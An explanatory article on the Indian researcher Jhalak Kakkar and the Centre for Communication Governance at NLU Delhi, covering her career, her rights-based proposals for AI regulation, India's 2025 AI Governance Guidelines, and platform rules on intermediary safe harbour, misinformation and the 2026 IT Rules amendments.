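# Jhalak Kakkar on AI governance, platform regulation and digital rights in India

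## Who Jhalak Kakkar is and how Indian technology rules are made

Jhalak M. Kakkar is an Indian researcher in technology law and the executive director of the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG), a research centre at National Law University Delhi. She works on how India should regulate artificial intelligence and online platforms, and on how much say the countries of the Global South (broadly Africa, Asia and Latin America) should have in international AI governance. She has written most of this work with colleagues, and some of it appears only under an institution's name. Much of it depends on points of Indian law unfamiliar to newcomers, such as whether a ministry had the power to issue a particular rule.

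### Career and current roles

Kakkar took a five-year degree in social science and law in Kolkata and began her career at PRS Legislative Research, a New Delhi organisation that gives Indian legislators non-partisan analysis of bills, budgets and policy. She stayed six years, according to the Centre for Communication Governance's profile *Jhalak M. Kakkar*. As an analyst she tracked legislation on science, technology, strategic affairs and natural resources, and later led PRS's work with Members of Parliament. CPDP's *Jhalak Mrignayani*, a conference biography, gives her title at PRS as Programme Manager.

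She then went to Harvard Law School on a Fulbright-Nehru fellowship for an LLM, a one-year master's degree in law. Afterwards she was a visiting researcher at the school, where she studied AI governance and the regulation of financial technology and blockchain. Lawfare's *Jhalak M. Kakkar* dates from this period. At CCG she managed the Technology and Society team before she became executive director, and she teaches at the university as a visiting professor. She was still executive director in July 2026, when she spoke on a human rights panel at the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to *Prof (Dr.) G.S. Bajpai participated in the United Nations Global Dialogue* (2026) on G.S. Bajpai's website.

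Her biographies mention several international appointments, some of which look out of date. The clearest current one is a seat on the board of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), where technology companies, civil society groups, academics and investors work together. CCG's profile lists her as an alternate member, but GNI's *Board of Directors* lists her as a full member for the academic constituency, and GNI is the better authority on its own board. Meta, Google and Microsoft also have seats there, which is relevant to her writing on what platforms owe their users.

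Her work at the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is well documented up to 2024, but it is unclear whether she still has a role there. GPAI is an intergovernmental initiative that India helped to found in 2020. Tech Policy Press' *Jhalak M. Kakkar* describes her as an expert member of its plenary of experts and of its data governance group, and the OECD's *Working Group on Data Governance* names her as a co-lead. But the "current" projects on that page date from 2024. In July of that year GPAI merged with the AI work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* describes a reorganised community of more than 500 experts.

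The third appointment, to a working group on AI capacity building, is almost certainly over. The group belonged to the Broadband Commission, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO set up, and it published its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transformation Competencies for Civil Servants*, in 2022. The report lists Kakkar among its many experts and contributors, but four other people wrote it. According to the ITU, the Commission's current working group deals with data governance.

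### What the Centre for Communication Governance does

CCG was set up in 2013 to get Indian law schools to engage more seriously with information law and policy. National Law University Delhi's *Centre for Communication Governance at NLU Delhi* describes two teams. The Technology and Society team works on free speech, assembly and privacy online, and the other handles national security and cyber conflict. Kakkar leads CCG with a faculty director, Daniel Mathew.

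The centre publishes academic research and submits comments on draft laws and policies. The university lists thirteen such submissions from 2019 and 2020. One, on draft rules for platforms, went to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which writes India's platform rules and leads its AI policy. Two others, both from 2020, concerned AI. One went to NITI Aayog, the central government's policy think tank, on its paper about responsible AI, and the other went to the telecom department on a proposed national AI "stack".

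Outsiders can trace the effect of some of this work. India's telecom regulator used language from a CCG submission in its rules on differential pricing, part of the net neutrality debate. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a criminal offence of sending "offensive" messages online. The lawyers in that case gave the court a CCG report on platform liability and drew on it extensively. Both examples come from the university's own accounts of its centre's influence, which are selected to show successes.

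CCG also runs an international summer school with partners in Hamburg and elsewhere, organises the South Asian rounds of a media law moot court, and holds workshops for people who work on communication policy. Kakkar has taught on a UNESCO online course for judges on AI and the rule of law. CCG's funders include foundations such as MacArthur and Hewlett, the UN Development Programme, and MeitY, the ministry that wrote many of the drafts CCG criticises.

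### Who wrote what

Kakkar shares authorship of many texts, so it matters whose view a given sentence expresses. She alone wrote a chapter on misinformation, so its arguments can be attributed to her without qualification.

Most of the other signed work has several authors. It includes articles on AI policy and a submission to the UN human rights office. A recent example is Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier (2026), in *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*. All three authors are responsible for its proposals, but outsiders can't tell who first suggested each one. Their names are in alphabetical order, and they write as "we" on behalf of Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI), a project that CCG and GNI launched in October 2025.

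MAP-AI also issues statements under its own name. Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI Submits Oral Inputs to the Informal Stakeholder Consultation* (2026) reports that it gave its views to a UN consultation on 18 March 2026. The statement was made on the project's behalf, but a footnote in Hickock, Kakkar and colleagues' *MAP-AI Oral Input into the Global Dialogue Stakeholder Consultation* lists Kakkar as one of four drafters, which is close to co-authorship. An open letter of October 2026 is weaker evidence of any one person's opinion, because a coalition of 80 organisations and experts endorsed it, according to Global Network Initiative's *News & Media Releases*. People endorse such letters as a whole, even if they would have worded parts differently.

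Kakkar reviewed or edited other CCG submissions that colleagues drafted. A reviewer can strike out what she thinks is wrong, so the credit is fair evidence that she found the argument sound enough to go to a ministry under the centre's name. But the argument may not have been her idea, and she might have put it more or less strongly.

Other texts from the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) have no named author. They represent the centre's position, and Kakkar, as its executive director, is unlikely to disagree with their main arguments, but they cannot be quoted as her words. CCG's catalogue of its recent newspaper and journal articles gives outlets and dates without bylines, so it does not show who wrote them. The older list on the university's site, which runs to 2020, gives a named author for every newspaper commentary, and none of them is Kakkar.

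The type of document matters as well as the byline when attributing views. A submission responds to a government's draft and mostly covers what is in it, so silence on a subject may mean only that the ministry did not ask. Kakkar also co-hosts a podcast from the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG). The centre attaches a notice that opinions are personal to the speaker and that the university does not subscribe to them. Attributions are safest when the same argument appears both in something she signed and in something the centre issued.

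### Intermediaries and safe harbour

India's main internet statute is the Information Technology Act 2000. It regulates "intermediaries", which Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026) describes as anyone who receives, stores or transmits electronic records for other people. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* gives telecom and internet providers, online marketplaces, search engines and social media sites as examples.

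Section 79 of the Act protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post, which lawyers call safe harbour. Parliament gave this protection its present breadth in 2008. The section's opening words, reproduced in UNODC's *Base de données sur la législation* (2000), give it priority over "anything contained in any law for the time being in force". If a user defames someone on a social network, the victim can sue the user, but the network is not liable as long as it meets the section's conditions.

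To qualify for the protection, a service must either only provide access to a communication system, or refrain from starting the transmission, choosing who receives it, and selecting or altering what it contains. It must also observe "due diligence" and follow the guidelines that the central government prescribes. It loses the protection if it helped to commit the unlawful act, or if it learns of unlawful material and fails to remove it quickly. In *Shreya Singhal*, the Supreme Court narrowed that last condition to apply only when the platform has received a court order or a government notification, rather than just a complaint from a member of the public.

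An intermediary that fails in its due diligence loses safe harbour, its exemption from liability for third-party information, but a claimant or prosecutor must still show that the platform broke some other law. NeGD's *The Information Technology Act 2000* (2000), a government guide to the statute, slightly oversimplifies this by stating that the intermediary becomes liable once it loses the exemption. Still, the threat of losing this defence is enough to make a cautious company that carries millions of posts a day delete material that a court might well have found lawful. Disputes about online free speech in India are therefore often argued as disputes about due diligence.

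It is not always clear who counts as an intermediary. In September 2026 the central government questioned whether Meta does for advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In July it had told Parliament that the status of a generative AI service, including a chatbot, depends on the nature of the service and its functions, as ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reported. Parliament designed the protection for companies that carry other people's words, so it does not easily fit a chatbot, which composes its own answers.

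### Acts, rules and advisories

Only Parliament can pass or amend an Act. Section 87 of the Information Technology Act lets the central government fill in the details by making rules, which it publishes in the official gazette. PRS Legislative Research's *Regarding IT Rules* explains that this arrangement is common because a government can change a rule quickly, whereas every change to an Act needs time in Parliament.

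Rules can be made quickly, but the law limits what they may do. Under section 87, they must serve "to carry out the provisions of this Act" (Indian Kanoon, *Section 87 in The Information Technology Act, 2000*, 2000). The section lists subjects for rules, including the guidelines that intermediaries must follow under section 79. A rule that goes further than the Act permits is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the power of the body that made it, and a court can strike it down. The government must also lay each rule before Parliament for thirty days of sitting, as the digital rights group SFLC.in points out, and the two Houses can agree to change or annul it, though the rule is usually in force by then.

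The most important rules for platforms are the IT Rules of 2021, which replaced a first set from 2011 and spell out what due diligence requires. The government amends them often, and two recent changes did not need a vote in Parliament. Digital India's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025) announced one, which revised the due diligence duties. The other, in February 2026, cut the time a platform has to remove unlawful content from 36 hours to three, according to Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026).

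An advisory ranks lower still. A ministry uses it to tell companies what it expects of them, and need not lay it before Parliament. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on 2 December that a MeitY advisory calls on platforms to show affected users the government takedown notices that concern them. Many free-speech advocates would welcome that request. The objection to advisories concerns their legal force more than their content. MeitY has issued advisories for years, but as ThePrint explains, no rule expressly tied them to safe harbour, so a platform could contest one or delay acting on it without any defined legal penalty.

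In March 2026 MeitY proposed to change this with a new Rule 3(4), set out in *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026), which would make complying with the ministry's advisories, clarifications, guidelines and similar documents part of due diligence. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported that an official said in August the ministry might bring this rule into force separately from the rest of the package. A central question in CCG's work on platforms is whether section 87 allows a ministry to give its own advisories such weight.

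### The constitutional rights

Both Rules and Acts must respect the fundamental rights in India's Constitution, and Kakkar's work on AI relies on three of them. Article 14 guarantees equality before the law, and courts also read it as a ban on arbitrary state action. Article 19(1)(a) gives citizens freedom of speech and expression. The state may restrict that freedom only by law, and the restriction must be reasonable and based on a ground listed in Article 19(2), such as public order, defamation or the security of the state. Falsehood alone is not a listed ground, which makes it hard to write a valid law against misinformation.

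The Constitution does not mention privacy. The Supreme Court recognised it as a fundamental right in August 2017, in *K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, had challenged Aadhaar, the government's biometric identity scheme. The government argued that the Constitution protected no right to privacy, citing Supreme Court decisions from 1954 and 1962. Nine judges unanimously disagreed, holding that privacy is part of the right to life and personal liberty in Article 21 and of the other freedoms the Constitution guarantees.

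The leading opinion in *Puttaswamy* also set a test for any intrusion by the state. A law must authorise the intrusion, it must pursue a legitimate aim, and the means must be proportionate to that aim. One judge also required procedural safeguards against abuse. A police force that scans faces in a crowd would therefore first need a statute authorising the scans, however well the software works. CCG spent two years studying what the judgment means for surveillance law. The Global Network Initiative's *The Surveillance Law Landscape in India & the Impact of Puttaswamy* (2023) introduces that study.

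The protection this test gives depends on how strictly judges apply it. When five judges applied it to Aadhaar in 2018, the majority upheld most of the scheme but struck down some provisions, including one that let private companies demand the number. The Constitution is a less certain tool against private companies because fundamental rights apply mainly against the state. In 2023, a Supreme Court majority held in *Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh* that people can enforce Articles 19 and 21 against private parties too, but it gave little guidance on how. Someone denied a loan by a bank's algorithm would normally still need a statute to rely on.

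## A rights-based framework for AI in India

Kakkar's most detailed writing on AI regulation dates from 2020, when government bodies in India were asking for comments on their first AI policy papers. She and Nidhi Singh, a colleague at CCG, argued that India should start from the fundamental rights in its Constitution and design its AI rules to protect them. In November 2025 a government committee reached some of the same conclusions, but it preferred existing laws and voluntary measures and advised against a separate AI law for now.

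### The texts and their dates

In July 2020, NITI Aayog's *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* proposed seven principles for AI, including equality, privacy and accountability, and derived them partly from the Constitution. It concluded that legal protection against AI's harms "largely exists, but needs to adapt". CCG sent NITI Aayog comments in its own name. Later that year, Kakkar and Singh reused much of that reply in *Comments to the Department of Telecom on the Discussion Paper*. The department was planning a national AI "stack" of shared technical layers for data, computing and applications. The telecom comments, which two other people reviewed and edited, give the fullest reasons for a rights-based framework.

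Kakkar and Singh also wrote a three-part series for CCG's blog, "Building an AI governance framework for India", published on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2020. In *Response to Call for Inputs*, they then condensed the argument for the UN human rights office, which was preparing a report on privacy in the digital age. They cite the first blog post for their four demands, the second for the effects on marginalised communities and the third for privacy.

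The UN response is undated. It must have been written after the blog post of 30 October 2020, which it cites, and before August 2022, when the government withdrew a data protection bill that the response describes as pending. The most likely year is 2021, when the UN office published a report on privacy and AI.

### The four demands

Kakkar and Singh want a higher threshold of responsibility when the government uses AI. The state decides who receives benefits, whom the police watch and how courts sentence offenders, so a faulty system can violate the rights of a large part of the population. They took the idea of grading rules by risk from the European Commission, which in 2020 was considering both a system's sector and its intended use to judge its risk. Much of their evidence is American, including COMPAS, a program that some courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Journalists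 at ProPublica reported in 2016 that it was biased against Black defendants, though its developer disputed their measure of bias.

For welfare benefits, they want a person to review the system's decision before it takes effect. For facial recognition in public places, they want public consultation first and compliance with the *Puttaswamy* privacy test. They do not offer a general rule for how much stricter the standard for government should be, so a legislator would have only examples to work from.

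Kakkar and Singh also want a horizontal framework, with one set of AI principles for all sectors. Financial regulators had already begun to write their own AI rules. Kakkar and Singh value these regulators' expertise, but they expect separate rules to diverge, and they doubt that every regulator has the technical staff to inspect a complex model. The principles they propose cover safety and reliability, equality and non-discrimination, privacy, transparency, and accountability.

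The telecom comments suggest practical tools for these principles. A checklist, based on one from European equality bodies, would be used to check whether a system puts a protected group at a disadvantage and whether its operator has a legitimate reason. "Model cards", short documents that accompany a model, would describe its performance for different groups and in different conditions. Serious privacy or security failures would be investigated the way air accidents are, to prevent the next one rather than to assign blame. Auditors would examine risky systems before launch, and an AI ombudsperson could hear complaints afterwards. Kakkar and Singh call at one point for "an overarching legislation or framework", which leaves open whether they wanted a single AI Act.

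On consumer and liability law, Kakkar and Singh are concerned about proof. A person injured by a product has traditionally had to identify a defect and show that it caused the harm. With an opaque AI system, the evidence is inside a model that the injured person cannot inspect and that even its developer may be unable to explain. They ask for a detailed study of whether Indian law is adequate for such cases, and suggest that Parliament might ease the consumer's burden of proof. They add that sector-specific laws, such as the Motor Vehicles Act 1988, will need changes to deal with autonomous vehicles.

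Finally, Kakkar and Singh demand that developers fit a system to the place where people will use it. A diagnostic tool trained on patients at well-equipped city hospitals may fail in a rural clinic with few doctors. The demand applies to Indian exporters as well as foreign suppliers, because India will import systems from the United States, Europe and China, and NITI Aayog hoped to make the country an "AI Garage" that builds products for 40% of the world. For sensitive uses, Kakkar and Singh suggest something like India's rules for medical devices, which require makers and importers to register a device with a central authority before they sell it. They also want periodic checks afterwards, because some systems keep learning in use.

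### Anonymous data, consent and inequality

Developers often strip names and other identifiers from personal data before training a model on it. Kakkar and Singh argue that this gives less protection than it seems to, because software can match the remaining details with other records and identify the person. A birth date, a postcode and a gender may be enough. The 2019 data protection bill mostly left anonymised data alone, so it would not have covered much of the data that AI developers use, even where someone could reverse the anonymisation.

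They are also sceptical of consent. People can meaningfully agree to a use of their data only if it is explained to them, and the organisation collecting the data may not know what its model will later infer. Giving notice is even harder when sensors in traffic signals collect data from everyone who passes. Even a well-informed user has little power to bargain with a large platform.

One remedy they discuss is the data trust, an institution with a legal duty to manage data in its members' interests, much as a mutual fund manager handles investors' money. They want trials before wide use, since Indian trust law does not provide for data as the subject of a trust. The telecom comments also recommend a right to object to fully automated decisions. EU law provides this right, but the 2019 bill did not, and neither does the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023.

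NITI Aayog's 2018 AI strategy proposed to find the biases in datasets and reduce them. Kakkar and Singh think this is useful but too narrow, because the datasets "arise from a biased, unequal and discriminatory world". In India that means caste and gender discrimination and economic inequality. Deleting the caste column from a dataset does not solve the problem if another detail, such as a surname or village, reveals much the same thing. In one of their examples, an employer's software learns to prefer punctual staff and so marks down people from poorer suburbs with long journeys to work. Marginalised people may also be missing from the data.

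This account of how discrimination could enter a system is persuasive, but the Indian evidence for it was limited in 2020. The main Indian example in the telecom comments is Telangana, a southern state that had begun to use AI and data analytics in distributing subsidised food. Kakkar and Singh list the dangers, including caste bias, the misclassification of poor families as non-poor, and failed internet connections. They give no figures for how often these problems occurred there, and acknowledge that the scheme was at an early stage and had shown some potential.

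### An illustration: deciding who receives food

In an invented case, an Indian state buys software from a foreign company to decide which households qualify for free grain. The software checks each application against vehicle, tax and electricity records to estimate whether the household is poor. It rejects an application from Meena, a farm labourer, because a cousin has registered a van at her address.

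Suppose a million households apply and 950,000 are eligible. If the software wrongly refuses 2% of the eligible households, 19,000 lose food they are entitled to, yet the company could still advertise about 98% accuracy. NITI Aayog warned in 2020 that a highly accurate system may still exclude citizens from services the state guarantees.

Under the higher threshold for government, the state would need a law authorising it to match these records and would have to show that the matching is a proportionate way to prevent fraud. An official would review each refusal before it took effect and could ask Meena about the van. That safeguard works only if the official has enough time, because someone who must clear several hundred refusals a day may simply approve them all.

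A horizontal framework would give Meena the same protection if the state's health insurance scheme later bought the software. Without one, the food department might have to explain its refusals but the health agency might not.

Reforming consumer law would help an applicant for free grain less, because India's Consumer Protection Act protects people who pay for goods or services and so probably doesn't cover her. She would more likely go to the High Court and argue that the state had violated her right to equality. An easier burden of proof would also help there if it required the state to show how the software reached its result, but Kakkar and Singh discuss that change mainly for consumers.

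The demand that AI fit local conditions might have prevented the error. A model from a country where most workers have payslips and few share a home with relatives will misclassify many Indian households. Before launch, the state could test the model on local applications and compare wrongful refusals by caste, gender and district. A test that included enough joint households would probably have revealed the problem with shared addresses.

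### The 2025 Guidelines

Officials disagreed about how far to regulate AI. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that one key official thought MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks, and that a member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council had called for proactive regulation. A subcommittee published a draft in January 2025 that drew more than 2,500 submissions. MeitY then appointed a drafting committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, which produced the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that November.

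The committee adapted seven principles, or "sutras", from a Reserve Bank panel on AI in finance. One is "innovation over restraint", which means that, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". Read strictly, that condition limits the principle to breaking ties. If two policies protect people equally well, the government should choose the one that leaves more room for innovation.

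The committee favours innovation even more in its advice to regulators, telling them to prioritise "real and present harm" and avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary. Kakkar and Singh start instead from fundamental rights. When the state intrudes on such a right, it must justify the intrusion whether or not anyone has yet documented harm. The Guidelines cannot override those rights in court, but they do little to make a ministry check that its system respects them before launch.

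This difference is clearest on government use of AI. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* recommend human oversight in sensitive sectors and training for officials who buy AI systems, but they set no higher standard for the state. The committee's survey of foreign policies describes one model for such a standard, New Zealand's charter for public-sector algorithms. The annexes on Indian law list statutes and regulators' rules, but none of the fundamental rights.

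The two sides are closer on a horizontal framework. The seven principles apply to every sector, and a new AI Governance Group would coordinate ministries and regulators. But the principles are not binding, and enforcement stays with sector regulators under existing laws. The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents that would encourage organisations to report failures without fear of penalties. This resembles the no-blame investigations in the telecom comments.

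The committee favours a graded liability system in which responsibility depends on a company's function, the level of risk and the care it took. It wants companies to provide accessible complaint procedures in several languages. It does not propose to ease the burden of proof, so a claimant might still have to show what went wrong inside a system that only the company can examine.

The committee agrees most closely with Kakkar and Singh on local context. It recommends locally relevant datasets, tests of fairness under Indian conditions and a risk framework that reflects Indian evidence. But it would generally rely on voluntary measures, whereas Kakkar and Singh suggested formal assessment before launch in sensitive cases.

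### The case for existing law

The government mainly argues that much of the harm people fear from AI is already illegal. Someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake can face charges under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code. A company that exaggerates what its AI product can do may break consumer law. The Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), which comments on the January draft, partly supports this reasoning, observing that many concerns people attribute to AI are common to digital technology in general. If so, a law that singles out AI might miss the same conduct carried out by other means.

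The committee also argues that, because AI is changing quickly and India has little systematic evidence of the harm it causes, detailed rules could soon be out of date or burden small firms for no benefit. Voluntary measures would produce evidence first, and regulators could later make some of them compulsory. The committee calls for an urgent review of gaps in present law, noting that the law against prenatal sex selection may need changes because AI could analyse medical images to determine the sex of a foetus. Sharma (2025), in *AI regulatory roadmap unveiled*, likewise reported that the panel saw an eventual need to revise laws, particularly on intermediaries. The committee's plan includes new AI laws as a long-term option.

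The argument is weakest on discrimination. For biased recruitment software, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* cite statutes on disability, transgender rights, wages, and atrocities against Scheduled Castes (the groups at the bottom of the caste order) and Scheduled Tribes (recognised tribal communities). These statutes cover particular groups or conduct, and India has no general statute against discrimination by private employers. The atrocities law creates criminal offences and is poorly suited to software that disadvantages a caste through an unintended proxy.

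The committee's approach was also weak on data protection. It relied on the 2023 Act to control the use of personal data in training AI models, while acknowledging that the Act was not yet in force. The government issued the necessary rules later that month, with most duties to begin eighteen months later. The committee also left open how far the Act's exemptions allow developers to train models on publicly available personal data.

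Critics of the January draft had already objected to its reliance on principles. The Internet Freedom Foundation (2025), a digital rights group, argued that ethical principles remain aspirations without enforcement and that India should write constitutional norms into binding rules. That is close to Kakkar and Singh's position, but the same regulators, still short of technical staff, would have to enforce those rules. Kakkar and Singh also asked for a precise but flexible definition of AI without supplying one, and they wrote before chatbots became widely used.

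Their case is strongest for the state's own systems. Meena can apply only to the government for her grain, whereas a customer who distrusts a bank's software can sometimes switch banks. The committee expects peer pressure and reputation to encourage good conduct among companies, but these have little effect on the state. A statute limited to government decisions about benefits, policing and sentencing would address the most serious concern without imposing new duties on every firm that uses AI. The case for a comprehensive AI law is less certain and depends on how many gaps the promised review finds.

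### Developments in 2026

The Guidelines are advisory. A columnist in Mint who had served on the Reserve Bank panel stressed that the government would decide which recommendations to carry out, and welcomed their "pro-innovation tilt". The government kept that emphasis in February 2026, when its press office's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (PIB, 2026) again presented innovation over restraint as a central feature of the policy. By mid-2026 India still relied on existing statutes, targeted amendments and voluntary standards, and new binding duties on deepfakes came through the IT Rules.

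Kakkar and CCG do not appear to have published a detailed response to the final Guidelines, so a comparison with her views must rely mainly on the earlier texts. The committee does cite CCG's research in its discussion of who counts as an intermediary, referring to a 2022 report on intermediary liability by Vasudev Devadasan. The committee concluded that safe harbour probably does not cover many systems that generate or modify content, and recommended amending the Information Technology Act to clarify their status. The government had still not settled that question in July 2026.

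## Regulating platforms: misinformation and the 2026 IT Rules proposal

In *Tackling Misinformation in Emerging Economies and the Global South*, a chapter she wrote alone, Kakkar argues that India should make social media companies disclose how they select and promote content, because rules about what users may post do not address the causes of misinformation. The government has since focused mainly on getting content removed faster. In 2026 it also proposed making the IT ministry's advisories binding on platforms, a change CCG considers unlawful.

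### The misinformation chapter

The chapter appears in *Digital Technologies in Emerging Countries* (2024), a Stanford collection edited by Francis Fukuyama and Marietje Schaake. Kakkar must have finished it in early 2023, because she describes a government fact-checking proposal from that January as still open for comment, and the government adopted the proposal in April.

She considers several ways of dealing with misinformation, including banning false content outright, and finds problems with each. Her examples of such bans include Singapore's 2019 law on online falsehoods and Germany's 2017 Network Enforcement Act, though the German law mainly made platforms remove material that was already criminal, such as hate speech. Her Indian example, Section 66A, is stronger. It banned offensive messages and false ones meant to annoy or insult, and police and officials kept using it after the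 Supreme Court struck it down in *Shreya Singhal*.

Another option is to let platforms regulate themselves. The European Union tried this in 2018 with a voluntary code on disinformation. Two years later the European Commission found that companies applied the code unevenly and that it lacked means of enforcement and redress. Kakkar expects self-regulation to work even less well in the Global South, where governments find it harder to get platforms' attention. Fukuyama writes in the collection's introduction that about 80% of Facebook's content moderation budget went to the United States in 2020, which supports the general point. But he also names India, with China, as a country large enough to impose its own rules on platforms, so the argument applies better to Nepal or Kenya than to India.

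India relies mainly on intermediary liability, the threat that a platform will lose its safe harbour. Kakkar illustrates the danger with a 2022 amendment to the IT Rules. Until then, a platform's terms of service had to forbid certain material, including patently false information that readers might take as fact. The amendment added a duty to "cause the user" not to post it. If that duty were read literally, a platform would breach it whenever a user posted something false, and would lose its immunity for hosting the post. Kakkar argues that rules cannot override the immunity, because section 79 of the IT Act grants it. The final amendment also required only reasonable efforts, which makes the literal reading less likely. Her practical worry is that a cautious company may still delete lawful posts, and falsehood is much harder to recognise than, for example, images of child abuse. Liability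 also depends on lawsuits, which are slow and expensive in India.

### Disclosure of algorithms and business models

Kakkar thinks these approaches neglect the reason misinformation spreads so well. Platforms earn money from targeted advertising, so they design their algorithms to keep people engaged, and sensational falsehoods are engaging. Removing a false post doesn't stop the algorithms from promoting others. She cites Facebook's admission, in a 2019 internal memo disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, that "the mechanics of our platform are not neutral".

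She therefore wants a new Information Technology Act to require disclosure. Platforms would explain when they use algorithms, how they develop them and which data affect the results. Regulators would receive detailed information and the public a simpler version, to protect companies' trade secrets. She suggests that India study how patent and drug approval systems handle confidential material. Independent auditors would check the platforms' systems, perhaps every quarter, and a public rating would show how well each company complied. Researchers would also get access to platform data. Since 2021 large platforms have had to publish monthly reports on the content they remove, but Kakkar finds the reports fragmented, and they do not cover how platforms rank posts and sell advertising.

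This order makes sense because a government will struggle to regulate a recommendation system if it does not know how the system behaves. But her evidence that ranking causes the problem comes mostly from leaked American documents and research outside India. Later experiments gave less clear results. In one, around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones, and those users saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Disclosure might therefore reveal a different cause from the one Kakkar expects, which is also a reason to have it.

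She acknowledges that disclosure could produce masses of data that nobody can interpret. She also excludes WhatsApp from the chapter, though she notes that misinformation is common on encrypted messaging services in the Global South. Friends and relatives forward most of what people read on these services, so disclosing how a ranking algorithm works would do little about misinformation there.

### The February 2026 rules on AI-generated content

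India still does not have the new Act that Kakkar hoped to influence, and MeitY has kept amending the IT Rules. On 10 February 2026 it issued rules on synthetic content, meaning audio, images and video that software has made or altered to look or sound real. According to SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026 AI and intermediary compliance* (2026), they took effect ten days later and require platforms to remind users of the rules at least every three months.

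Lawful synthetic content must carry a label. MeitY's draft would have required the label to cover 10% of an image, but the final version requires only that it be prominent and easy to notice, according to Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026). Synthetic audio must begin with a spoken disclosure. Platforms must also attach metadata that helps trace the content's origin, and use technical measures against unlawful AI content. The government told Parliament in July that platforms that fail to comply lose their safe harbour, as *AI Safe Harbour Rules* reported.

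The same amendment sets a three-hour limit for obeying takedown orders, which applies to all unlawful content, whether or not AI produced it. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) covers the new deadlines, which include two hours for complaints about intimate images. Speed is easy to justify for those complaints, because a fake nude can reach thousands of people in an afternoon. It is harder to justify for a political post that a police officer considers unlawful, since three hours is hardly enough for a company to get legal advice.

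Kakkar wants to know why a platform showed an image or recording to a million people, but labels only give users information about the item itself.

### The proposal to make advisories binding

On 30 March 2026 MeitY published further draft amendments. The most important for CCG is Rule 3(4), which would make obeying the ministry's advisories a condition of safe harbour. Other changes would extend the government's code for news publishers to ordinary users who post about current affairs, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on Indias Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics* (2026). SFLC.in (2026) asked MeitY to withdraw all the draft amendments.

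CCG's May 2026 response, *CCG NLUD's Written Submission*, deals only with Rule 3(4). Sarkar, Srivastava and two other researchers wrote it, and Kakkar and her colleague Shashank Mohan reviewed and edited it. MeitY had promised not to disclose the comments it received, so the public can read only those that their authors publish.

CCG's first objection is that MeitY lacks the power to make this rule. Section 87 lets the government specify what due diligence involves. Sarkar and colleagues argue that Rule 3(4) instead declares in advance that whatever the ministry issues later will count as due diligence, without specifying anything. The wording of section 79 also supports this objection, though they do not make the point. It requires intermediaries to observe guidelines that the government may "prescribe", which the Act defines as prescribe by rules, and an advisory is not a rule.

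They also argue that the proposal avoids Parliament, because the government must lay rules before both Houses but need not lay advisories. The ministry could therefore impose new duties that Parliament had no chance to annul. This is a serious constitutional concern, though CCG's label for it, "procedurally ultra vires", is less convincing. MeitY could lay Rule 3(4) itself before Parliament in the normal way, and in *Atlas Cycle Industries v. State of Haryana* (1979) the Supreme Court held that failure to lay an order under a similar clause did not make it invalid. The objection is stronger as an extension of the first one. Parliament gave the government a power to make rules, and the government may not delegate that power to itself in a looser form.

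CCG's third argument relies on *Shreya Singhal*, which held that a platform is obliged to remove content only if a court order or government notification requires it on a ground listed in Article 19(2). Sarkar and colleagues infer that the government must identify particular content and address the platform directly, whereas an advisory may be general and go to a whole class of companies. The government can answer that *Shreya Singhal* concerned the duty to remove unlawful posts, while Rule 3(4) concerns due diligence, a separate condition in section 79. That answer fails if the government in practice uses advisories to tell platforms what to remove.

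The remaining objections concern how the ministry would use the power. It could issue its own interpretations of the IT Rules, and platforms would have to follow them before any court had considered them. The draft requires each document to be in writing and state its legal basis, but does not require the ministry to publish it. A user whose post was removed might never learn that an advisory was the reason.

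CCG expects platforms to remove too much as a result. That is plausible, but its evidence is indirect. It cites press reports that government blocking orders doubled to 24,000 in a year, which shows that officials are ordering more removals but not that platforms are deleting lawful posts to be safe. Newer figures don't show this either. Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, compared with 28,000 a year earlier. The government attributes most takedowns of the last two years to fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children, while SFLC.in found that most of the content taken down after protests in May was political. Neither claim establishes how many of the posts were lawful.

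### An advisory in practice

MeitY issued one such advisory in October 2026, during a wave of protests. It urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content, add labels and context, and run awareness campaigns, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026). It added that any action they took had to comply with the Act and the Rules.

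Suppose a user posts a video of a protest with an exaggerated crowd estimate. The platform can now read the advisory, decide the post is harmless and leave it up. Under Rule 3(4), a prosecutor could argue that the platform had ignored a binding document and so lost its immunity. The post might still be lawful, in which case the platform would win, but few companies would fight that case over one video.

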